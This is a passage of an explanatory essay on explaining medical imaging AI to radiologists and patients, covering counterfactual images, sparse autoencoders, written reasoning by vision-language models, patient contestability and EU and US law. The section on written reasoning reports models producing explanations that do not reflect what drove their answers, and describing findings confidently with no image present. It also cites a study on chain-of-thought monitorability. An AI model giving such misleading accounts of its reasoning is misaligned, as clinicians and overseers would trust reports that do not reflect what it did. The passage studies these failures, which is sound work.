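Here $x$ is a negative X-ray, $y$ is a positive one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many images. The generators changed how white the lungs looked, which is a genuine sign of COVID-19, but they also added or removed left-right markers and altered the edges of the image.

These generators learned how two groups of images differ, not what a particular classifier used. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) presents a method, designed for people without medical training, that changes an image so that a given classifier would make a different prediction.

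Researchers check a counterfactual by running the classifier on it to see whether the answer changes, and by measuring how much it differs from the original image. They may also ask radiologists whether the change makes medical sense, as in *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), which applied another GAN method to chest X-rays.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that a generator explains one black box with another. Their method, which doesn't use a generator, starts with an image that the classifier calls healthy and finds the most similar image that it calls diseased. ReX has already identified the pixels that were enough for the "diseased" answer. The method then shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy image towards the values of those pixels, step by step, until the answer changes. If that fails,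 it tries a larger rectangle.

They compared the method with GANterfactual and a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. The tests used 560 brain MRI images and 277 photographs of skin lesions. A counterfactual counted as a success only if it changed the answer and stayed within a set distance of the original. On the brain images, their best version succeeded 85% of the time at a fairly strict distance limit. GANterfactual changed the answer for most brain images, but only by altering them substantially, and its results resembled each other more than the originals did. On the skin images, the generators succeeded more often when the limit was loose.

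However, Kelly and colleagues ran the rival methods with default settings, which may not have suited these images. They have also not yet tested whether clinicians find the new counterfactuals useful.

A diffusion model can replace a lesion on a mammogram with healthy-looking tissue. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) describes one that learned what normal tissue looks like from mammograms in BI-RADS category 1. The researchers made the images to train better classifiers, but the same images could test an explanation. If the score for the 58-year-old's flagged mammogram fell from 91 to 20 when healthy tissue replaced the lump, the lump or its immediate surroundings mattered. If it fell only to 88, most of the score must have come from elsewhere.

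### Switching off features inside the network

Another way to test a cause is to change the network's internal values instead of the image. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, compare this to disabling a gene to learn what it does. In their view, a Grad-CAM heat map suggests a hypothesis about the model but gives no natural way to test it.

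A sparse autoencoder makes such a test possible because a researcher can switch off its units, or features, one at a time. In Nakka's Mammo-SAE, the network describes each position in a mammogram with 2,048 numbers, $x$. The autoencoder converts them into 16,384 features, $z$, and then tries to rebuild the original numbers:

$$z = \max(0,\, W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\,z - x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

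The first part of the loss is small when the copy is accurate, and the second when few features are active. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. To test a feature, a researcher sets it to zero, rebuilds the numbers and runs the rest of the classifier on them.

The classifiers in this study predicted whether a mammogram showed a mass or suspicious calcifications, not whether the patient had cancer. Nakka ranked the features by their average activity in images with and without each finding. The classifiers relied mainly on a small group of these features. In several cases, keeping only about ten top features and switching off the rest almost restored the original AUC. Switching off more than ten top features and keeping the others made the AUC drop sharply.

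Feature 13867 was the most active for suspicious calcifications, and Nakka considers it clinically meaningful. Feature 15699 responded to an irrelevant area of the background and was active whether or not calcifications were present. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model relies partly on confounding factors.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion because Nakka switched features off in groups, which doesn't show what feature 15699 did on its own. If that feature is about equally active in every image, it may add the same amount to every score and have no effect on which patients the classifier flags. To meet the causal view's standard, someone would need to switch off that feature alone and see which answers change.

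Because the autoencoder's copy is never perfect, Stevens and colleagues calculate what it leaves out and add it back, so that only the chosen feature changes in the test. When they altered features that matched the markings on birds, the predicted species changed as expected.

The names of the features can also be wrong. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) had a model describe 100 features from each of two networks that process CT and MRI scans. A separate run of the same model then tried to pick the right description from five, and succeeded for 83 features of one network and 70 of the other. But no experts checked the descriptions, and the dataset excluded disease, so the study doesn't show whether such features correspond to signs of cancer.

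### Whether the altered image is a fair test

If covering a lump with a black square lowers the model's cancer score, the cause may be the square, which no real mammogram would show in the middle of the breast, rather than the loss of the lump. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) makes this objection to methods that cover features with preset values, and proposes a generative adversarial network (GAN) that produces more plausible images.

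One reply is to use random patches as a control. DeGrave's 1,000 random patches also made the images unnatural, but very few had as much effect as the markers. Another reply is to vary the mask. Kelly and Chockler let a program use parts of other images as masks, and define a stricter kind of explanation that must hold under several different masks.

Kelly and colleagues reply that an audit doesn't need realistic images. If a tiny change with no medical meaning changes the classifier's answer from "healthy" to "diseased", the auditor has found a fault. That is a good reason for engineers to use unrealistic images, but such images are less useful to a radiologist, who wants to know why the classifier flagged this patient, not how it would respond to an image that no scanner would produce.

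More realistic images create a different problem, because a generator may add changes that don't affect the classifier's score. Suppose the generator makes a lump smoother and the surrounding tissue darker, and the score falls. A radiologist may conclude that the margin mattered when only the brightness did. DeGrave and colleagues found that their classifiers reliably classified the generated images as the opposite class, so the generators changed enough to alter the answer, but some of the visible changes may not have contributed.

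An engineer can solve this problem by making the changes one at a time, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers and shoulders. In the example, the engineer could restore the original brightness but keep the smoother margin. If the score rises again, the brightness was responsible. This takes more work than showing a doctor a pair of images, but without it the doctor can only guess which difference mattered.

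Shortcuts spread across the whole image are harder to test. In Zech's study, most regions were each enough to identify the hospital, so masking any one of them would probably have made little difference. A search for the smallest sufficient set might return a patch of blank background without revealing that the cause was the hospital's image processing. Sparse autoencoders may work better because a researcher can switch off a feature at every position at once, if the autoencoder has isolated the right one.

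### A cause of the score need not be a sign of cancer

The marker in DeGrave's study changed the network's answer, so on the causal view it was a reason for that answer, even though it gave no reason to think that the patient had COVID-19. Critics can fairly say that a doctor who asks for a reason wants to know about the patient, and that she learns only about the software from a reason in the causal sense.

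Testing at more hospitals doesn't always remove the difference. Zech and colleagues point out that shortcuts based on common medical practice, such as detecting the chest drain used to treat a collapsed lung, may work at many hospitals. A network that relied on the drain would still be of little use in an emergency department, where it could miss patients who didn't have one yet.

Supporters can answer that the method is meant to find bad reasons. Once they know that a marker raises the score, an engineer can retrain the model and a radiologist can disregard the flag. An explanation limited to recognised signs of disease would never reveal the marker. This is a strong reply for anyone trying to find errors, but supporters who give it accept that a causal explanation doesn't by itself justify a diagnosis.

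To justify a cancer flag, a doctor also needs evidence that the feature is associated with cancer in patients. Mattioli and Pelillo describe a stricter standard from the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, who hold that causal claims in medicine need both statistical evidence and a mechanism. A counterfactual mammogram provides neither for the breast itself, since it only shows how the AI's score depends on the image. BI-RADS malignancy rates supply some of the statistical evidence, and studies of how tumours grow may supply the mechanism.

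Suppose the 58-year-old's score falls sharply when an engineer smooths the spiculated edge of her lump on the X-ray and changes nothing else. The doctor can then tell her that the software responded to a feature that often accompanies cancer. If the score barely moves, a doctor who is concerned about that edge should not cite the software as support. But the lump is still spiculated, and the patient may need a biopsy whatever the software responded to.

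## The view that the AI should explain itself in words

People who hold the fifth view want software to explain itself as doctors do, in sentences that a colleague can check against the images and dispute, such as a BI-RADS description. Smoothing the edge of a lump on an X-ray may show an engineer what changed the software's score, but doctors rarely argue with each other that way.

### The case for written steps

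*The Need to Move Beyond Explainability Toward Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zafari, Soliman and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI used in mammography should explain itself in words. A chain of thought is reasoning that a language model writes out step by step, usually before it answers. Most AI models go straight from image to diagnosis, skipping the steps a radiologist takes: describing each abnormality, comparing views and earlier examinations, deciding whether the images contain enough information, and combining the evidence into a recommendation.

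Zafari and colleagues propose a model with explicit stages for these steps, in which breast density affects how the later stages work. They add that existing datasets are not yet good enough to train such a model.

The proposal resembles a concept bottleneck, but sentences can express more than a fixed list of findings. Suppose the software writes that the 58-year-old has a mass in the upper outer left breast, visible in both views and new since her last mammogram. Her radiologist opens the earlier images, finds the same mass, unchanged, and so knows to reject the claim that it is new.

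Some researchers have begun to collect data for training AI to explain itself. *MammoExpert* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,379 mammograms for which nine senior radiologists recorded what they saw, its detailed features and their conclusion. A model that learned to write out these steps was about 4% more accurate at separating benign from malignant lesions than one that answered directly. The gain may have come from writing out the reasoning, but training on the extra labels could also have helped. The images came from sources such as Google Images and PubMed, and two thirds showed cancer, so the result is weak evidence about screening.

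### How a model turns an X-ray into sentences

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) studies MAIRA-2, a vision-language model (an image network joined to a language model) that writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports. The image network turns each X-ray into 1,369 lists of numbers, called visual tokens. A small adapter network converts these tokens into the form the language model uses for words. The language model receives them along with the request and, where available, the patient's earlier image and report.

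From all this, the language model calculates a probability for every possible next word (strictly, a word or part of one). It adds a word and repeats the calculation with the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid x, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid x, q, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the image, $q$ the request and $w_t$ the word at position $t$.

Suppose the text so far is "The mass has a", and the model gives "spiculated" a probability of 0.6 and "smooth" 0.3. If it writes "spiculated", the word "suspicious" becomes more likely later on, because the two often occur together in reports. Each word depends partly on the image and partly on the words before it, and a reader can't tell how much each contributed. A written explanation can influence the model's answer only if it comes before the answer.

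Looking inside the model can't yet reliably show whether its explanation matches how it reached its answer. Bouzid and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on MAIRA-2, had another language model describe the autoencoder's features, and tested how well each description predicted when its feature would be active. Only 288 of 16,384 features scored above 0.75 (1 is perfect), and 46% scored below 0.5, the level of guessing.

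### Two systems and their accuracy

*MammoSeek* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes reports on mammograms. Its language model looks at all four images, writes a first impression, and gets a list of suspicious spots from a detector. It zooms in on the spots it selects, then assigns a BI-RADS category and describes its findings. The table compares the full system with a version that has no language model. The report score, F1, combines the share of reported findings that were correct with the share of real findings that the system reported, and a perfect score is 1.

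| | American images | Vietnamese images |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, full system | 0.824 | 0.818 |
| AUC, without the language model | 0.811 | 0.828 |
| Report score, full system | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Report score, without the language model | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The reports are much weaker than one might expect from the AUCs, even though the test was lenient. For a mass, the system only had to name the right type of finding and didn't have to get the shape or margin right.

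Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the diagnostic accuracy comes from the image models. A formula determines whether to recall the woman, using three scores from image models and the language model's BI-RADS category. It does not use the description of the lesion. If the language model found nothing but the formula still calls for a recall, the report lists the highest-scoring spot, so the stated finding did not come from the language model.

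*CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) recorded 501 radiologists from 71 countries as they reasoned aloud about chest X-rays and traced the relevant parts of each image with a cursor. A model trained on both the words and the cursor positions was 62.7% accurate on 600 X-rays from two other collections. It was correct on 71.0% of the normal images and 54.3% of those with disease. A model trained on the words alone was 52.3% accurate, barely more than the 50.5% from training on ordinary reports, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the cursor positions.

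Three radiologists rated the factual accuracy of the best model's reasoning at 4.5 out of 5 on one collection and 4.6 on the other. But its final findings were wrong in more than a third of cases, so a reader who judged the model by its written reasoning would have trusted it too much.

### Reasons that fit the answer

Critics object that the model may write reasons to fit an answer it would have given anyway. It has learned which reasons usually accompany which diagnosis, so it can write "spiculated margin" because it is likely to label the case "suspicious", whatever the margin looks like.

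Training may do little to prevent this. In *Bilateral Evidence Selection and Reasoning for Mammography Vision–Language Models*, Zhou, Arefan and Wu (2026) trained a model to give a lesion's type, features such as shape and margin, a diagnosis, and a short explanation. The last stage of training rewarded the model for correct labels and a correct diagnosis, but not specifically for a correct explanation.

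Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested the objection in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, using six language models and 150 questions from a medical exam benchmark. Each model answered a question and said which clinical concepts its answer was based on. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the deleted concept as a real cause of the original answer.

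One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. Deleting the heart defect changed the model's answer, but deleting the facial features did not. Across all the questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when deleted, ranging from 19.2% for symptoms to 31.8% for anatomy.

These figures don't prove that the other concepts played no part. If two clues indicate the same disease, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged, just as the calcifications and the hospital's marker could replace each other in the four-region example. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It might also explain why cited concepts passed less often when the answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%), since easy questions may contain more clues than a model needs. The test may also overstate a concept's influence. The models sometimes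 changed their answers when the researchers merely repeated a question, so some of the changes after a deletion may have been due to chance.

### Removing or changing the image

Bolla and colleagues used written questions without images. The nearest equivalent for X-rays is to remove or alter the image and see whether the text changes.

Sharma and colleagues asked four models to interpret a chest X-ray but supplied no image. All four reported disease every time. The researchers then supplied real X-rays with the diseased region blacked out and counted how often each model still reported the finding.

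| Model | Still reported the hidden finding |
|---|---|
| Trained on radiologists' words and cursor positions | 4% |
| Trained on radiologists' words only | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (general-purpose) | 19.6% |
| MedGemma 1.5 (medical) | 47.4% |

Training on human reasoning can evidently make the text depend much more on the image, but the model that did best here also reported disease when it was given no image.

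Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a text-only language model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the benchmark, it beat the leading image-reading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. The questions must have contained clues to the answers, and a screening mammogram doesn't come with such clues. But the experiment shows that a convincing description of an X-ray is no evidence that the model looked at one.

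In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models for a mammogram's BI-RADS category, a confidence score and a one-sentence explanation, in that order. The models could also choose "none of the above", which was the right answer when the researchers replaced the mammogram with a blank image or an unrelated photograph, or left it out.

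| Model | Chose "none of the above" with a real mammogram | Chose it without one |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 0% |
| Lingshu-7B | 0% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.8% | 91.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.7% | 91.0% |

MedGemma always assigned a category, with a confidence of about 95 out of 100, even when there was no breast to assess. InternVL usually detected that the mammogram was missing, but it was rarely right about real ones. None of the four models did better on real mammograms than a program that always picks the most common category.

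A model may keep its answer when the image changes because it misread the new image, not because it ignored it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked yes-or-no questions about a finding, then swapped in another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite. Three vision-language models changed only 48 to 54% of the answers they had originally got right. An image classifier with no language model changed 59.5%, so misreading probably explains much of the failure to change answers. One medical model, however, answered "yes" whatever the image showed.

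There is also evidence that a model's written reasoning can affect its answer. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about X-rays and other scans, changed one clinical detail in each model's own reasoning, such as the side of the body or the size of a lesion, and let the model continue from there. The answer changed to match the edit in 73.5% of cases for one medical model and 61.6% for another. But this experiment tested only whether the text affected the answer. A model could describe a lesion that isn't there and then reason from it consistently, and both models relied more on the text when a plain grey image replaced the scan.

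Written reasoning may also become less complete. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that better pretraining makes models better at reasoning without writing down their steps.

### Checking the claims against the image

Defenders can reply that a written argument is useful if a radiologist can check every claim in it, whatever process produced it. Second readers already check colleagues' reports this way, without knowing what the first reader was thinking.

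One of Nam and colleagues' cases shows how a written explanation can help. InternVL correctly gave a mammogram category 0, meaning the woman needed more images, but its explanation described the breast as normal, which would have meant category 1. The answer counted as a success in an accuracy test, but a radiologist who read the explanation would have seen that it didn't support the answer.

The reply works only if radiologists can practically check the explanation. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) argues that it is hard to verify from text alone how a conclusion follows from an X-ray, and that software should show the evidence on the image. A sentence about a spiculated margin would then come with an outline of that margin. A radiologist still couldn't check claims such as "the overall pattern is suspicious" and could reasonably give them no weight.

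Checking an explanation also takes effort, and fluent text may discourage readers from doing it. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), experts rated a model's reasoning as accurate and useful, and seeing it in full increased their trust and saved them time. Greater trust is dangerous when the reasoning is wrong, and ratings can't show whether readers catch more of the AI's mistakes. A randomised experiment on written explanations with 101 radiologists offers more direct evidence on that question.

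Anyone who makes this reply, even in its strongest form, has to give up the claim that the text explains the model. In a concept bottleneck model, a radiologist who corrects "spiculated" to "smooth" changes the model's estimated probability of cancer. If she makes the same correction in a MammoSeek report, the recall score doesn't change, because the formula never used the description. Showing that the description is false therefore doesn't show that the recall is a mistake.

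She also can't check anything the text leaves out. Every sentence about a lump could be true even if the AI's score came from a scanner artefact.

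## The view that the patient is owed a reason she can challenge

According to the sixth view, the hospital owes the patient the information she needs for her own decisions, including anything that would give her grounds to object. The 58-year-old whom the clinic has recalled has different decisions to make from the radiologist's: whether to come back, agree to a biopsy, or ask for a second opinion. She also can't check a sentence about a spiculated margin against the image, as a radiologist can.

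Some information that helps a radiologist, such as a similarity score for a prototype, is useless to the patient. Other facts may matter more to her than to a radiologist, such as whether the manufacturer tested the software on women like her. The duty to inform her before she consents to a biopsy is much older than AI. In Britain, for example, the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that doctors must tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and any reasonable alternatives.

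### What a patient should be able to find out

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020) that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis, and that this right should determine how much anyone has to explain. A bare right to disagree would not help a patient much, so they list 13 pieces of information she should be able to get.

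| What she may contest | What she should be able to find out | What this protects |
|---|---|---|
| The use of her data | what types of data the AI used; where they came from | her privacy, and her safety if a record is wrong or out of date |
| Bias | what data the AI learned from; who labelled them; how anyone tested it for bias | fair treatment |
| Performance | how accurate the AI is; how testers measured this; the key indicators behind the diagnosis; the alternatives and their probabilities; what would lead to a new decision | her safety if the diagnosis is wrong |
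| The division of labour | what the AI did; what the health professionals did; who is legally responsible | her safety if doctors rely on the AI too much |

Few patients will want all of this. Ploug and Holm would require doctors to tell every patient only that AI gave advice and that the doctor used it. The manufacturer and the hospital would have to keep the rest ready in case a patient asks, and the hospital would have to train its staff to explain it.

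Suppose the 58-year-old once had a lump removed from her left breast. She asks what data the software used and learns that it had only her X-rays and no record of the operation. She can then ask the radiologist whether the marked spot is the scar. This is a realistic concern. One American hospital has studied Transpara separately in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips (*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*).

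Someone also has to act on the patient's objection. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, define contestability as whether patients and pathologists can inspect, challenge, override or appeal an AI's output. In their example, a pathologist overrides the AI's grade for a tumour and records the disagreement, which triggers a review. Holm (2024) also wants patients to have the right to get a second opinion and to refuse AI.

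Ploug and Holm say that contestability doesn't make AI less accurate, because it requires very little insight into how the model works. Most items on their list do require little insight, but the "key indicators" are an exception. A hospital could truthfully tell the patient that the key indicators were the four images of her breasts, but that would be useless to her. It would be more useful to say that the software responded to the edge of the lump, but the evidence on heat maps shows that this may be false. For this item, their proposal needs a faithful explanation, as the other views do.

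### Why a heat map may not answer her question

Ploug and Holm later argued, in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025), that current explanation methods leave many of patients' reasonable questions unanswered. They start from the philosopher John Passmore's idea that an explanation has to clear up whatever puzzles the person who asked. For example, an adult who asks why Jones died learns nothing from the reply that all men are mortal.

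The 58-year-old might have several doubts that a heat map would not resolve. She may want to know how certain the finding is before she agrees to a needle biopsy. Her doctor should then tell her how accurate the software is and why the radiologist followed its advice. Or she may be surprised, because she feels well and had assumed that any lump would be a cyst. In that case, she needs to hear why the images don't establish that it is one. She may also suspect that something is wrong with the process, for example that the hospital has a financial interest in the software.

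Ploug and Holm overstate one part of their case when they write that most explanation methods describe how a system works in general, not why it gave a particular output. Grad-CAM maps and counterfactuals both concern the output for a single image. But their conclusion doesn't depend on this claim, because even a perfect account of why the software gave the patient's lump a score of 91 would not include who tested the software or why the radiologist agreed with it.

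### What patients say they want

Members of the public don't always put explanations first. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. Each jury's 18 members spent five days listening to experts and discussing the evidence, then chose between three imaginary AI systems for four tasks.

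| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Job recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than a human expert, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than an expert, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

For the two medical tasks, 86% and 92% of jurors chose the most accurate system. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Jurors cared more about explanations for job applicants and offenders, who could use them to improve their prospects. One juror thought an explanation of a kidney match would matter only if something went wrong and an inquiry followed, which is close to the situation Ploug and Holm have in mind.

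A much larger survey seems to contradict the juries. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) questioned 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Of those who answered the relevant question, 70.2% preferred a highly accurate AI whose reasoning they could follow to a more accurate one they couldn't follow.

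How the researchers asked the question may explain much of the difference. The jurors could see that a full explanation meant accepting an AI worse than a human expert. The patients chose between "high" and "higher" accuracy, without figures, so they may have thought they were giving up very little. They also answered a questionnaire during a hospital visit, whereas the jurors decided after five days of evidence. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* compares the juries with a dermatology survey in which patients ranked explainability above accuracy, and concludes that preferences depend heavily on context.

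Studies of breast patients show more clearly that most want a radiologist involved. For *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (2025), Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues surveyed 518 women who came for screening in Dallas. Of these, 74.1% thought the clinic should get their consent before using AI, and only 4.4% were comfortable with AI alone reading their mammogram. Of those who answered a question about abnormal findings, 88.9% would want a radiologist to review anything AI flagged before they booked further tests. Only about 15% of the women screened took part, so the results may not be typical.

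In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, Singh, Crean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 people at a breast clinic in Dublin, where half the patients had come about a symptom. Two thirds (66.1%) would prefer a radiologist even if AI were more accurate. If the radiologist and the AI both made a mistake, 73.7% would hold the radiologist and the developer responsible.

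Patients also care about who owns the software. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 Australians eligible for screening to choose between hypothetical programmes, then weighted each feature by how much it affected their choices. Moving ownership from the health department to a profit-making international company lowered a programme's appeal by 0.84. Raising the AI's accuracy from better than 75% of radiologists to better than all of them increased it by only 0.55, or 0.022 per percentage point. But respondents differed widely. About 40% cared most about accuracy, and 42% were strongly against AI. The study did not test whether explanations mattered.

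Disclosing a fact may not be enough to make patients act on it. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to choose between imaginary visits in which AI diagnosed a rash. A clinician's presence made people 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. Representative training data added 11.9 points compared with no information about the data, but telling people that the data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy patients made no significant difference. Perhaps people who heard nothing already assumed the data was unrepresentative, or those who were told didn't see why it mattered for their own rash.

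Women who want a choice about AI may still accept it. In a Scottish study of AI in screening, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, only 93 of 17,421 women (0.5%) opted out, so a programme can offer a choice without losing many participants. But none of these studies gave women different explanations of a real flag, so they can't show which one would help a woman decide.

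### What European law gives her

If the 58-year-old lives in the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about her that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision, she can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 gives her access to her personal data and, at least for these automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

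In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on what that information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It has to cover the procedure and principles used, but doesn't have to disclose the algorithm. The court also suggested telling the customer how different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

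The 58-year-old probably can't use this ruling, because a radiologist looked at her images and signed the report, so the decision to recall her was not based solely on automated processing. She might have a case if the radiologist had merely approved the software's result. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a 2023 ruling means a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A radiologist who confirmed every flag without looking at the images might fit that description, but PRAIM's radiologists, who rejected about half of their alerts, would not. It is uncertain how the court would apply a ruling about credit to radiology.

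A woman screened as in MASAI might have a better argument. In that trial, the software's score determined whether one radiologist or two read each woman's images. If a single radiologist missed her cancer, she could argue that an automated decision had denied her a second reader. She would still have to show that the effect on her was significant enough for Article 22.

Even if Article 22 doesn't apply, the 58-year-old can use Article 15 to ask for her personal data. That should include the software's score and marks if the hospital stored them. She would then know that her lump scored 91, but not why the software gave it that score.

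The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which generally include AI that helps doctors diagnose disease. Article 13 requires manufacturers to make these systems transparent enough for hospitals to "interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias and overrule it. These duties would help the radiologist, and so might protect the patient, but they don't entitle the patient to an explanation.

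Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, if it significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so a radiologist's signature would not in itself remove the right. But the article applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as software that sorts emergency patients or assesses who is eligible for public healthcare. Medical devices are normally high-risk under a different part of the Act, so Article 86 doesn't cover an ordinary mammography classifier and gives the 58-year-old no right to an explanation.

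She can't yet rely on Articles 13 and 14, even indirectly, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2028 for the rest, including medical devices (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The 2026 changes also aim to remove double regulation, so device law may end up covering some of the same requirements (Wery, 2026, *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only gave Brussels more time.

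One disclosure rule did take effect in August 2026, but it covers people who interact directly with AI, such as chatbot users, and the 58-year-old never interacted with the classifier.

### What American rules give her

In the United States, the FDA regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption excludes image-analysis software, so a manufacturer can't avoid regulation by adding an explanation. The FDA also does not require a reason for every flag, since it has cleared mammography products that show only scores and marks.

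FDA clearance doesn't give the 58-year-old a right to an explanation or a way to contest the result, whether or not a radiologist signs the report. She can read the public clearance summary, which gives the software's accuracy and describes how it was tested. Those details cover two of Ploug and Holm's 13 items. Federal mammography rules entitle her to a plain-language summary of her results, but they don't require it to mention AI.

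In practice, she would have to take her questions to the radiologist. At the American hospital that studied Transpara in women with earlier breast surgery, the software's output was only advice, and the radiologist made the final decision about recall.

### Two explanations for the same patient

Suppose the 58-year-old's clinic belongs to the English screening programme. The radiologist looked at the spot that the software marked and saw a small lump with an unclear edge. When the patient asks why the clinic has recalled her, a doctor might say:

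> Our AI is 97% accurate, and it has found cancer in your left breast. The red area shows what it detected, a lump with spiky edges. The company tested it on thousands of women, so we know it isn't biased. You need a biopsy.

This is greatly overstated. The 97% is the share of healthy women whom the software correctly leaves unflagged, not this patient's chance of having cancer. The software marked a suspicious spot, but it can't establish that the spot is cancer. The red area may not show what raised the score, and the software did not report spiky edges. Even a large test doesn't rule out bias unless the testers compared results for different groups of women. More images might show that the patient doesn't need a biopsy.

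The evidence would support this explanation:

> A radiologist and a computer program both checked your mammogram. The program marked a spot in the upper outer part of your left breast, but we can't reliably determine why. The radiologist looked at that spot and saw a small lump. Its edge isn't clear enough on these images for her to know whether it is harmless. About three in four women we call back do not have cancer. We would like to take more X-rays and do an ultrasound scan. If these don't show whether the lump is harmless, we may offer you a biopsy. We would first explain its risks and what could happen if you wait, and you would decide whether to have it. The radiologist decided to call you back. You can ask for another radiologist's opinion, and we can show you how the company tested the program and which women it included.

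The three-in-four figure comes from NHS England's results for everyone the programme recalls, not only women whom software flagged. The doctor admits the reason for the score is unknown but gives the patient something another radiologist can check. The last sentence is honest only if the clinic can arrange a second opinion and has the test results available. Much of what Ploug and Holm ask for therefore depends on how the hospital organises its work, not on how the model works.

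### Whether the doctor's own reasons are enough

Someone could object that the patient doesn't need to hear about the software, since the second explanation relies so heavily on what the radiologist saw. When one radiologist points out a lump to another, nobody explains to the patient how the first one noticed it. Ploug and Holm partly accept this objection. They expect most patients to be satisfied with their doctor's explanation and agree that a doctor's exact reasoning is also partly hidden.

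The objection is mostly right for a woman whose radiologist saw the lump and judged it suspicious. Another doctor can check that finding, and it justifies more tests even if the software's score came from a scanner artefact. The clinic should still tell her that it used AI, because many women want to know and telling her takes only a sentence.

The doctor's reasons are not enough if she is only repeating the software's verdict. Gerdes (2025) warns of "double paternalism", in which the doctor follows advice she can't understand and the patient then follows the doctor. The patient would think she was getting a doctor's independent judgement when she was getting the software's score. She could find this out by asking why the radiologist followed the AI's advice. "Because it is usually right" might be an acceptable answer, but then the patient should also hear how often it is wrong.

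The objection also leaves out women whom the clinic doesn't recall. When PRAIM's radiologists rejected an alert, some of the women presumably received a normal result without learning that the software had marked a suspicious region, so they couldn't contest the disagreement. In the Dallas survey, 92.6% of those who answered said they would probably or definitely have further tests if AI flagged their mammogram and the radiologist did not.

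If clinics told every woman when a radiologist rejected an AI alert on her X-ray, many healthy women would worry and ask for tests they didn't need. A clinic could instead have a second radiologist review each rejected alert. That would give these women some protection without asking them to judge who was right, but they still wouldn't know there had been anything to contest.

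## How to tell a true explanation from a merely plausible one

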